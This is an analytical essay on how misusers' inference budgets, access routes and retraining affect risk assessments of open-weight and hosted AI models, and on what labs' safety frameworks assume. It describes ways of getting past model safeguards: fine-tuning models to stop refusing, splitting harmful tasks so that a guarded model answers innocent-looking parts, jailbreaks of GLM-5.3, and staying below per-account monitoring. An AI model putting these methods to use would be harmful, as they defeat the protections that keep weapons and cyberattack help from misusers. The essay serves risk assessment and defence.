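In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who train large AI models with potential for malicious cyber use. The proposal had not become a binding rule when the Biden administration left office a year later. It would not have covered American customers, and the reporting requirement would not have applied to someone running an already trained model on eight rented GPUs.

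The identity check depends on which company the misuser chooses to rent from, so an assessor can't treat it as a fixed property of open-weight release. A misuser with a stolen cloud account can also rent GPUs in the victim's name, at the victim's expense.

### Ord's argument that inference costs reduce the danger

Toby Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), a technical report for the research organisation GovAI, that open weights matter somewhat less than they used to, and the cost of inference is central to his argument. He considers a future in which developers stop getting much from larger training runs and models improve mainly by using more inference on each task. A person with free weights would still have to pay for that inference. If training stalled at roughly the level of GPT-5 while the inference used per task grew a hundredfold, running the model would make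 up most of the total cost, and free weights would save relatively little.

Ord applies the same reasoning to theft and open release, and rightly claims only a modest effect in both cases. Stealing weights becomes somewhat less attractive because the thief still has to pay for the chips and electricity to run the model. Open-weight models become somewhat less useful to ordinary users and somewhat less worrying as a way for dangerous capabilities to spread.

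He also makes an exception for misusers who want very good performance on a few tasks, such as getting the information needed for a chemical or biological weapon, rather than to run a model at scale. Inference scaling increases the risk from these misusers, because a weaker model can reach the required standard if they spend enough on each answer. This makes more models dangerous, including open ones that would otherwise have fallen short.

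Sixty long answers come to about a million output tokens, which eight B300s can generate in under ten minutes if they process all the answers at once. At the prices above, renting the GPUs costs less than $200, even with an hour of setup. If each answer needed a hundred times as many tokens, the computing time would rise to about 13 hours and the total cost to roughly $1,200, which a novice could still afford. The exception therefore covers nearly all of the biological case that worries assessors most.

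The argument is stronger for hacking. A billion tokens of agent work on K3.1 Pro costs about $500. If an attack required a hundred times as many tokens, it would cost $50,000, which would exclude a novice but not a criminal group. If it required ten thousand times as many, it would cost $5 million, which only states and perhaps the richest criminals could afford.

The argument also depends on how developers use additional computing power. In Ord's scenario, further post-training brings only small gains, so most improvement has to come from inference the user pays for. He acknowledges that developers may instead use inference during training, for example to produce training data for the next model. In that case the developer pays once and the improvement goes into the weights. K3.1 Pro looks like such a case. By Moonshot's account, it received substantially more reinforcement learning, in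 which a model practises tasks and training reinforces what worked. On the company's own test of exploiting real software flaws, it scored 81%, against K3's 33%. Anyone who downloads the new weights gets that improvement without paying for longer runs.

### What open weights allow besides volume

A misuser with the weights can also change the model. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei et al., NeurIPS 2025) examined how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent on a small fixed budget. The attacker could retry tasks, let the agent take more steps, rewrite its prompts, reorganise its workflow, or train the model further on its own successful attempts. Eight hours on one H100 GPU, worth about $36, raised the agent's score on InterCode CTF, a set of hacking puzzles, by more than 40% relative to its baseline.

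The 40% rise is relative, so it could take an agent from solving 50% of the puzzles to solving 70%, or from 10% to 14%. The result still shows how little an attacker might have to spend. The $36 is about 0.1% of a novice's $30,000, and renting H100s has since become cheaper. At the rate in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), the same 8 hours would cost $22. Several of these methods, such as retrying and rewriting prompts, also work on a hosted model, but having the weights lets an attacker retrain the model and do all of this unobserved.

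In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before its release. They assumed an attacker who has strong technical skills, a training system as good as OpenAI's and a seven-figure budget for GPU time, but who can't build such a model from scratch.

The researchers first trained the model to stop refusing, by rewarding it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. For biology, they then trained it with a web browser and specialist data, including laboratory protocols to which another model had added errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles in a computer terminal.

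The biology training made a large difference on some tests. On one set of long questions about making biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the altered model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. The altered model still fell short of experts at finding errors in protocols. It scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI considered below its "High" risk threshold, on all but one of OpenAI's internal biology tests. On tests by the non-profit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and three to five points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with browsing.

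The hacking training raised scores on professional-level puzzles only slightly, within the margin of error, and no version of the model completed a simulated network without hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early, which practice on hacking puzzles didn't fix.

This result is compatible with that of Wei and colleagues, whose attacker gained so much for $36. The developer had already given gpt-oss extensive training of the same kind, so a further round had less to add. Wei and colleagues also counted gains from retries and better prompts. Cheap improvements are most likely where the developer has left easy ones undone, so the $36 figure doesn't apply to every model, but it does show that some can be improved for very little money.

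Wallace and colleagues also tested whether an attacker could use more inference to make up for a lack of skill. In biology, asking many copies of the model the same multiple-choice question and taking the most popular answer did not raise scores. In hacking, they estimated from a fitted curve that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. At $10 per attempt, the average for AISI's cyber runs, that would cost under $4,000 per puzzle, so money is a weak limit here. Wallace and colleagues note that hundreds of failed attempts against a live system would probably alert its defenders, but this limit does not apply to someone searching published code for flaws.

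The study supported OpenAI's decision to release gpt-oss and is good evidence that this model added little to the risk in 2025. It provides much less evidence about K3.1 Pro. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that OpenAI's simple agent software and small training sets may have led them to underestimate what an attacker could achieve. They also did not apply the same training to rival open models.

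Changing a model as large as K3.1 Pro would be far more expensive than Wei and colleagues' experiment. Spheron estimates that the weights alone, at the full precision developers often use for further training, would need 24 B300s, at a total of $161.76 an hour. Training would need even more memory. But cheaper methods exist, and only one person has to do the work, since others can download the altered copy. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

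An assessor can add this to the formula by subtracting a one-time cost, F, from the misuser's money and multiplying by the new useful share:

**Useful self-run budget = u × min((W − F)/q, G × h × H)**

Suppose a novice has $30,000 to spend on tokens at $0.50 per million, and refusals waste half of them. The novice gets 30 billion useful tokens. If the novice instead pays $5,000 for an altered model that never refuses, the remaining $25,000 buys 50 billion useful tokens. A novice who wants to use K3 for hacking might not need to pay for an altered model, because K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks in CAISI's tests.

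### Why the budget has to cover years

A provider that discovers a dangerous ability in a hosted model can tighten its filters the same day or withdraw the model. Constantin (2026) points out in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. A developer deciding whether to release one therefore has to consider what misusers will be able to afford later, when inference costs less.

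The most recent figure for the decline comes from Nvidia, whose chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in November 2026 that the cost of AI tokens had fallen by nearly 60% since May, according to DoNews. If that rate held for a year, costs would fall to about 16% of their starting level, roughly a sixfold drop. This is within Epoch AI's earlier estimate of a five- to tenfold drop per year. But Nvidia has an interest in advertising cheap tokens, and six months is a short period to extrapolate from.

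Tokens can get cheaper even when GPU rents rise, because newer chips and better software produce more tokens per GPU-hour. DoNews reports that B300 rents had risen more than 60% since the chip's launch.

For a fixed set of weights, the decline is probably slower than sixfold. Part of the general fall in prices comes from newer, smaller models that match older, larger ones, and K3.1 Pro will stay the size it is. Better hardware and software can still lower the cost of running an unchanged model. SemiAnalysis' *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6* reports that moving two earlier Kimi models from H200s to B200s, and to a more efficient 4-bit number format, made tokens up to 2.95 times cheaper. But most of that gain came from the new format, and K3.1 Pro already uses a similar one, so its users can't make the same saving again.

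The table projects the price of a trillion tokens of agent work, starting from $500,000 today. The slower rate, a halving each year, is an assumption for one fixed model. The faster rate is the sixfold decline implied by Nvidia's figure.

| Years from now | Price if it halves each year | Price if it falls sixfold each year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 1 | $250,000 | $83,000 |
| 2 | $125,000 | $14,000 |
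| 3 | $63,000 | $2,300 |
| 4 | $31,000 | $390 |

A search that only a well-funded group can afford today will fall within a novice's $30,000 budget in about a year and a half at the faster rate, or just over four years at the slower one. A developer deciding whether to publish a particular model should start with the slower rate, because it better predicts what that model will cost to run. Someone estimating the total danger from open models should use the faster rate, because misusers can switch to a cheaper model that does the same job.

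Old weights can also become less useful for hacking, as companies fix the software flaws that a 2026 model can exploit and defenders with newer models find others before attackers do. Knowledge of how to make a pathogen does not go out of date in the same way. An assessor projecting a misuser's budget several years ahead should therefore worry more about biology than hacking, even though today's evidence that larger budgets help is stronger for hacking.

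### Removing dangerous material before release

A developer that can't control who uses a model or for how long can still choose what to train it on. Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training data, saying that it did not want the open release to extend what freely available models can do.

Constantin reports that on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The cuts therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but they reversed only about a sixth of the new training's improvement over K3's score of 33.3%. Publishing both versions' scores is unusual and useful, because it lets outsiders see the safeguard's benefits and drawbacks.

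The cuts apply to everyone who downloads the model, whichever machine they use, and they don't depend on bans or identity checks. But a misuser with more money may be able to make up for them. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of tokens added a little over five percentage points. If K3.1 Pro followed the same pattern, three to four times as many tokens would recover the lost 9.5 points. If inference prices fell sixfold a year, the same money would buy that many tokens in under a year. The comparison is rough because it applies the slope from one test to another, and gains usually shrink as a score approaches 100%.

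A misuser could also try to restore the missing knowledge through further training. The evidence on how hard this is comes mostly from biology and is mixed. OpenAI roughly halved some biology material in gpt-oss's training data, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that reduction. Halving is a mild reduction, and a model can still learn a fact from the copies that remain. O'Brien and colleagues reported in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that filtering dangerous biology from training data more thoroughly made models harder to retrain for harm.

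Rival models limit what one developer can achieve this way. Moonshot reports that DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same exploit test, nearly five points above the released K3.1 Pro. If V4.1-Flash is close in size to V4 Flash, which runs at home on two desktop computers, a misuser can use it to avoid both Moonshot's cuts and the $87-an-hour machine.

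## Misusers who switch between hosted and open-weight models or combine them

A misuser who can switch between open-weight models can also switch from a hosted model to an open-weight one, or use both on the same task. A budget calculated for one model alone is therefore too low if a misuser whose account is banned continues with another model. It can also overstate the danger of releasing a model that only lets people do what they could already do for less money.

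### Added risk over the best existing route

A route is any model, or combination of models, that a misuser can get access to and afford. The added risk of a release is the success it makes possible beyond the best route already available:

**Added risk = P(success by the best route after the release) − P(success by the best route before it)**

Both probabilities are for the same misuser, with the same money, time and skill. The probability after the release includes routes that combine the new model with older ones. Suppose a novice has a 30% chance of success with the best open model, a 25% chance with a new hosted model, and a 50% chance with both. The hosted model adds 20 percentage points, even though it is less effective than the open model when used alone.

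This measure depends on the order of releases. If two companies release equally capable models a week apart, the first release accounts for all the added risk and the second for none. Each company could then excuse its own release by saying it expected the other to go first, so an assessor should report the total risk as well.

Misusers don't always choose the best route. Brown and colleagues mention the man who set off a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, who had asked ChatGPT questions even though open models were available. Assuming that misusers choose well is therefore cautious, but it is right for the more capable ones.

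### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The added risk of a hosted model depends heavily on how good the best open model is at the time. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, which puts models from different years on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, with a score of 337 against 368 for Claude Fable 5.2. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

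Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that, on its own general index, open models had trailed by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was around three months, according to *Open-weight models*.

Epoch's latest estimate covers hacking, where the lag is longer. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model on Epoch's cyber index, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scores where the closed frontier stood six to seven months earlier. AISI had found a gap of four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. But it warned that open models might not repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

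The measured lag also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a much longer lag on those whose questions are private. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, so public benchmarks may overstate open models' abilities.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General ability | 3 months |
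| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

An open-weight model that is only slightly behind overall can be far behind in one field. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind when its weights came out. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2% in a joint British and American test of hacking ability that July, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The best open model overall may also be the wrong one for a given misuse. Moonshot cut hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training, so a hacker might do better with GLM-5.3.

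The gap varies by task even within hacking. On a test of finding software flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% and Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On a test of building exploits for such flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. None of these estimates measures the lag in biology, and AISI warns against extending its result to other fields.

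### When more inference makes up for a weaker model

A misuser may not have to wait for open models to catch up if extra inference can close the gap. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that matching a model's performance with a tenth of the training compute requires about 25 times (10^1.4) as much inference. A task that takes 100 million tokens on the stronger model would then take 2.5 billion on the weaker one.

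Ruiloba Portilla's own example gives a smaller factor of 14, or 10^1.16. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the models with less training needed 1.6 million tokens, while those with ten times as much training needed 111,300. Earlier work that Ruiloba Portilla cites put the factor between 10 and 100, so 25 is a rough middle value.

The misuser pays in dollars, however, and open models are often cheaper per token. At the developers' advertised prices, each of AISI's 100-million-token runs on "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Using 25 times as many tokens would raise the cost to $1,150 with GLM-5.2, but only to about $30 with V4-Pro, which is less than the cost of one Opus run.

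That saving matters only if the weaker model keeps improving as it uses more tokens. On "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of 32 and then stalled, despite its limit of 100 million tokens. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was not a leading hacking model itself. AISI can't tell whether models stall like this because they lack hacking skill or because they have trouble sustaining a long plan.

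Larger models also tend to gain more from each extra token on harder, longer tasks. Ruiloba Portilla compared OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, the larger of which used nine times as much computing power in training. On SciCode, a set of scientific programming problems, the larger model gained 5.15 times as much per additional token. On tau2-bench, which tests agents in customer-service conversations, the smaller model gained more. Two models are weak evidence, but the factor of 25 is probably too low for a long attack and too high for routine work.

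On tasks that both models can do, the open-weight one is cheaper. Where both solved a task every time, AISI's cost per task was $15.17 with Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. In a similar comparison, it was $12.50 with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro. Where the weaker model succeeds only sometimes, the misuser can compare cost per success. A run costs $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Opus, so GLM-5.2 costs less per success if its success rate is more than 54% of Opus's, provided the misuser can recognise a success.

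Open models can already do some hard tasks. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six recent Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 per exploit. A novice's $30,000 would pay for about 30, though a novice might struggle to set up the work as the researchers did.

### Combining a weak model with a strong one

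A misuser can also divide a task between models. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, a weak model without safeguards did most of the work, and a strong model with safeguards answered only the hard parts, which looked innocent on their own. The researchers define the uplift from the strong model as:

**Uplift = success rate with both models − success rate of the weak model alone**

They tested this on the 50 biology questions mentioned earlier, which are multiple-choice, using the small open model Qwen2.5-7B as the weak partner.

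| Strong model | Correct when asked directly | Correct in combination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3% | 50.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0% | 46.0% |
| o3 | 31.3% | 68.8% |

Direct requests scored low mainly because the strong models refused them. The best ordinary jailbreak the researchers tried on GPT-5 reached only 18.7%.

The uplift is smaller than these jumps because it is measured from the weak model's score, not from the score on the direct request. Brown and colleagues describe the weak model as close to random guessing, which would score 25% if the questions have four options each, like the set they came from. On that assumption, GPT-5 added about 26 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 21. The gain came from the strong model's answers, not merely from extra computation. On questions that the strong model would answer when asked directly, splitting the task lowered the score.

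The experiment is weaker evidence that combining models adds risk beyond the best existing route. Brown and colleagues kept only questions on which DeepSeek V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 all agreed, and treated the agreed answer as correct. Because anyone can download DeepSeek V3, a misuser could have asked it directly without using GPT-5, so the added risk for these questions was close to zero. Combining models matters most when a task has parts that no open model can handle.

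Where it does matter, volume limits offer little protection. The researchers allowed only twelve calls to the strong model per task. At 2,000 tokens a call, that is 24,000 tokens, which would cost less than a dollar on Claude Fable 5.2 even if all of them were output. A new Anthropic account could pay for about 500 such tasks a month under its $500 cap. All the other tokens go through the open model, so the strong model's provider can't count them.

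The strong model's refusals still had some effect, since GPT-5 answered only 48.3% of the partial questions. A provider may also detect the pattern across many requests. For this kind of misuse, an assessor should measure how often safeguards stop the partial questions, because an account's token limit will rarely be the main constraint.

### Three routes to the same result

To see how much the choice of route can matter, suppose each attempt at a task takes 100 million useful tokens and attempts are independent.

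With the hosted model alone, half of all attempts succeed, but safeguards waste 95% of the tokens, so each attempt uses 2 billion. At the $0.89 per million tokens estimated earlier for agent work on Fable 5.2, an attempt costs $1,780. An open model alone wastes no tokens, and an attempt costs $50 at $0.50 per million on a rented machine that is kept busy, but only one attempt in 50 succeeds.

In the combined route, the open model handles 99 million tokens and the hosted model handles the other million across 100 short questions. Short questions with long answers cost about $37 per million tokens on Fable 5.2, which brings the cost of an attempt to about $86 across both models. This example assumes that one in five attempts succeeds.

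| Route | Cost per attempt | Chance per attempt | Average cost per success | Hosted tokens per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted only | $1,780 | 50% | $3,560 | 4 billion |
| Open only | $50 | 2% | $2,500 | None |
| Combined | $86 | 20% | $432 | 5 million |

The combined route is by far the cheapest. It uses 5 million hosted tokens, 1/800 as many as the hosted route. These cost about $184, which is within one new account's $500 monthly cap. Halving the cap to $250 would not affect this misuser.

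With $1,000, the misuser could have made 20 attempts using the open model before the hosted model was released, for a 33% chance of at least one success. That budget would not cover even one attempt using the hosted model alone, so an assessor who tested it in isolation would conclude that it added no risk. Combining the two models allows 11 attempts and raises the chance of at least one success to 91%, so the hosted model's release added 58 percentage points of risk.

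### What tighter access is worth once an open model catches up

Suppose next that another developer publishes an open model that succeeds in one attempt in five without any help, still at $50 an attempt. The same $1,000 now gives the misuser a 99% chance of success. Withdrawing the hosted model would lower that chance by about one point at most, whereas before the release it would have cut the chance from 91% to 33%. The hosted provider's identity checks and bans may work as well as before, but they prevent much less harm.

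Something like this has begun to happen in hacking. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 and says they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. In August, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which, like Mythos Preview, can build complete exploits without human help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues tested GLM-5.3's safeguards for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026). Simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but none of them worked on Claude models with safeguards. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but its account suggests that the restricted release gave defenders about four months' head start.

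Keeping Mythos 5 from the public still limits attackers' ability to build exploits, because GLM-5.3, which anyone can download, is worse at building them. eWeek describes a six-hour test in which GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. The restriction does much less to stop attackers from finding flaws, since GLM-5.3 scores about as well as Mythos 5 at that.

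## What published assessments and safety frameworks assume about budgets

Whether a test shows the risk a new model adds depends partly on how much inference the testers let the model use. Governments and developers publish a lot about how they test models for dangerous abilities, but they seldom compare the amount of inference used in a test with the amount a misuser could obtain, and their rules rarely require them to.

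### Budgets in published tests

Government testers publish some of the clearest figures. The table lists two of their tests on "The Last Ones" alongside two other assessments from earlier sections.

| Assessment | Release mode | Stated budget | What open release changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI and CAISI on Kimi K3 | Open weights, compared with closed models | Ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens | Nothing in the budget |
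| AISI on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Open weights, compared with closed models | Up to 100 million tokens per attempt | Nothing in the budget |
| Wallace and colleagues on gpt-oss | Open weights | A seven-figure sum for GPU time | Testers retrained the model |
| Clymer and colleagues' example safety case | Hosted | Less than $30,000 per novice | Not applicable |

The two government tests set their limits in tokens, which don't correspond to any one misuser's budget. One full-length attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 costs $85, enough to pay for 71 with V4-Pro. Equal token limits are sensible for comparing models' hacking ability, but they can understate what someone with a fixed sum could do with a cheap open model. V4-Pro was far enough behind that all 71 attempts might have failed, but an assessor can't assume the same of the next cheap model.

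The gpt-oss study comes closest to describing both a budget and the person spending it, because OpenAI was about to publish the weights and had to consider what a skilled attacker could do with them. But its seven-figure budget is for retraining, and the study doesn't specify how much inference the attacker would use afterwards.

A published score is hard to interpret if the budget isn't reported. AISI points out that most agent evaluations give a model's ability as a single number, which doesn't show how much computing power the testers allowed before stopping.

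### What the companies' frameworks ask for

A safety framework is a company's published policy on when a model becomes dangerous and what protection it then needs. It would be a natural place to set an assumed inference budget for misusers, because it already describes the misusers the company is worried about. None of the frameworks from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic gives an amount.

| Framework | Misuser's resources | Effort put into tests | Open release |
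|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Novices with basic technical training, and experts; money not stated | Approximate what the assumed misuser could get from the model; inference budget not stated | Tests should include retraining |
| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | "Low to medium resourced" for weapons; not stated for cyber | "Appropriate" inference; amount not stated | Weaker protection of the weights is acceptable if the benefits of release outweigh the risks |
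| Anthropic, May 2025 (since replaced) | From people with a science degree to moderately resourced state programmes | Enough to extrapolate to realistic attackers; amount not stated | Tests of safeguards may be impossible to pass |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | From people with a science degree to teams with millions of dollars | Not stated | Not stated |

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tests should approximate everything the misuser in the company's threat model could get out of the model. Testers use the most capable settings, a version that almost never refuses, and the best agent software available. If OpenAI plans to release the weights, testers should also retrain the model. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release.

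That standard is demanding, but it doesn't specify how much inference testers should use. The most capable setting affects how long a model thinks about each answer, not how many answers a misuser requests or how many days an agent runs. A tester who spent $10 on a task and one who spent $10,000 could both claim to have followed the policy. When OpenAI decides which risks to track, it asks whether the same actor could have done the same harm for the same money with the tools of 2021, but it doesn't apply that question to its tests.

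The Preparedness Framework still governs OpenAI's decisions. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document on how it meets EU and Californian rules, and described the framework there as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists inference among the things testers should adjust to suit the risk scenario, along with the software around the model. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the scenario involves "low to medium resourced actors", but Google doesn't say how much money that means. The phrase could cover both a novice with $30,000 and a criminal group with $1 million, which could buy 33 times as much inference. For cyberattacks, Google sets its threshold without describing the attacker's resources.

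Google DeepMind acknowledges that others may put far more effort into drawing dangerous abilities out of a model than Google puts into assessing the risk, and concludes that evaluations should err on the side of caution. It makes one exception, for AI research, where it doubts that anyone will try much harder than Google itself. That seems fair, since a company that uses its own models for research all day is in effect testing them with a large budget. Google has no equivalent test for misuse, because its employees don't use Gemini to carry out attacks.

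### How Anthropic dropped its number

Anthropic once had a rule about using 1% of compute for elicitation, which is the work of getting the best performance out of a model. The rule was in its first policy, in 2023, which also called for a sixfold buffer between the models Anthropic had tested and the danger level. If the 1% referred to training compute, a $100 million training run would have implied spending $1 million on elicitation.

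In October 2024, Anthropic replaced both rules with a general requirement to match the efforts it expected from potential adversaries. It explained in its change log that specific methods can become outdated as research advances. That is a reasonable objection to fixing a percentage for years ahead, but a weaker one to stating how much the testers spent on each assessment.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) turned the general requirement into a test, which a model passed if researchers with enough resources to stand in for realistic attackers tried to get useful help from it and failed. The researchers had to work on a version without safety training, because a misuser might find a jailbreak or steal the weights. At a minimum, they had to retrain it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. The test is close to OpenAI's standard and has the same gap, since "enough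 resources" can mean almost any amount.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), rewritten in February, contains no such test, but it describes well-funded misusers more concretely than the previous version. Its example for novel chemical and biological weapons is a programme with millions of dollars and the support of people with recent PhDs from leading universities. Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, and it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. A Risk Report could state an inference budget, but the policy doesn't require one.

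So Anthropic, which has the most concrete description of a rich misuser, no longer commits to testing with that misuser's resources. It may well do so anyway, but outsiders have to check each report to find out, and they can't hold the company to a standard that is no longer in its policy.

### Laws and official guidance

Lawmakers have mostly based their thresholds on training compute. As Ord notes, the EU AI Act places extra requirements on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's AI safety law combines a compute threshold with a revenue threshold. A model's legal category therefore doesn't depend on how much inference its users can afford.

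The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign to show that they meet the Act's duties, covers inference more fully. Signatories agree to match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in each risk scenario, and the Code lists inference among what they may need to adjust. Like Google, the Code leaves the amount to the developer, but it gives a regulator grounds to ask why a company concerned about criminal groups tested its model with only a novice's budget.

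American guidance is voluntary. The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) recommends practices for identifying, measuring and reducing misuse risk, but it sets no binding requirements about misusers' resources, elicitation or open release. NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, added an appendix on model evaluations after more than 70 experts commented on the first draft.

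### Hosted and open models get the same inference budget

Release mode affects which safeguards companies can count on when they assess a model and whether they test retraining, but not how much inference they assume the misuser has.

OpenAI lists three claims a developer might make about malicious users: that they can't get the model to help, that monitoring will catch them in time, or that only trustworthy people have access. A developer that publishes the weights can no longer make the last two claims, and retraining the model undermines the first. Anthropic similarly warned in a footnote to its 2025 policy that its tests of safeguards might be "difficult or impossible" to pass for a model with public weights.

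Google DeepMind may skip its full assessment when it gives a model to a small number of trusted testers and judges the remaining risk acceptable. For open release, it can accept weaker security for the weights if the benefits of publishing them outweigh the risks. The framework doesn't set out how Google would weigh the two, and an estimate of the risks would have to include how long people could run the model.

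An assessment can leave out the inference budget with little error when a misuser needs sixty answers about biology. The misuser can afford those answers under any release mode, so whether they get them depends on the safeguards. The budget matters more for hacking. In the earlier examples, a novice got 1 billion tokens from one hosted account before being banned, and 60 billion by renting machines to run an open-weight model. At 100 million tokens per attempt, those budgets allow 10 and 600 attempts.

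Suppose a model succeeds in one attempt out of 100. An assessor who makes ten attempts has a 90% chance of seeing no success, and could easily report that the model can't do the task. That report would be roughly right for the novice with the hosted account, whose ten attempts give only a 10% chance of success. But it would be badly wrong for the novice with the open weights, because the chance of at least one success over 600 independent attempts is 99.8%. A test limited to the hosted novice's budget therefore can't justify an open release, however carefully the testers retrain the model first.

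The choice of budget also affects arguments about what a rival has already released. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm this rigorously, judge that the change won't meaningfully raise overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind counts a similar, poorly protected public model as evidence that its own release adds little risk. Anthropic requires approval from its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust when such an argument plays a major part in a decision.

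All of these policies depend on a comparison between models, and the result can depend on whether the models are compared at equal tokens or equal cost. A cheap open model looks weaker at equal tokens. For a company with a hosted model, this error favors caution, because the rival's release gives it less of an excuse to accept more risk, but it can lead the open model's developer to underestimate the risk of its own release.

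### Brown's criticism and the dispute over Deep Think

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has made the best-known case that these frameworks are out of date. In his Stanford lecture slides, *RL for LLMs* (2026), he calls safety evaluations "broken". He writes that testers typically spend less than $100, while a determined state could easily spend $10 million on inference.

The published cyber tests are consistent with the lower figure. Ten of AISI's $85 runs with Opus cost $850, less than a ten-thousandth of what Brown thinks a state could spend. A novice with $30,000 could also spend 300 times as much as a $100 test costs, and the frameworks of all three companies treat people with modest skills as a serious concern.

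A dispute about Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think shows how this affects a release. Deep Think runs Gemini with much more inference on each problem. *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine* reports that on ARC, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% and a preview of Deep Think scored 45.1% at 100 times the cost.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) describes Deep Think as an optional setting of Gemini 3 Pro. Critics objected that Gemini 3 Deep Think came out without its own safety report. Google had published a separate safety document, the *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card*, for the previous version.

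In remarks reproduced by thezvi in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Brown argued that they were missing the point, because anyone willing to build software around a model and pay for still more inference could already go well beyond Deep Think. He added that most safety frameworks date from about 2023, before extra inference made such a difference. He wanted developers to measure what a model can do inside really good software with a given amount of spending, such as $1,000.

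Brown is right that a report on Deep Think alone would have covered only one more point on the capability curve. But his argument is a reason for Google to do more testing. If customers can exceed Deep Think's performance by spending more on Gemini 3 Pro, Google needs to know what Gemini 3 Pro can do at those budgets. The critics were also right that a ready-made setting gives novices the benefit of extra inference without the software they are least likely to have built themselves, and Brown's reply doesn't address this.

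The benefit of more inference depends on the task. On ARC, a hundredfold increase in spending added 14 percentage points, or about two points per doubling. In AISI's cyber tests, each doubling of tokens added a little over five points, so a hundredfold increase at that rate would add about 35. A developer therefore can't infer from ARC puzzle scores how much a high-inference mode adds to a model's hacking ability.

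Under its current rules, Google DeepMind checks for important changes in ability when it finishes a round of post-training, and uses the result to decide whether a new version needs another full assessment. A setting that lets the same weights run for longer requires no new training, so unless Google treats the setting itself as a new version, a large gain that comes only from inference could go unchecked.

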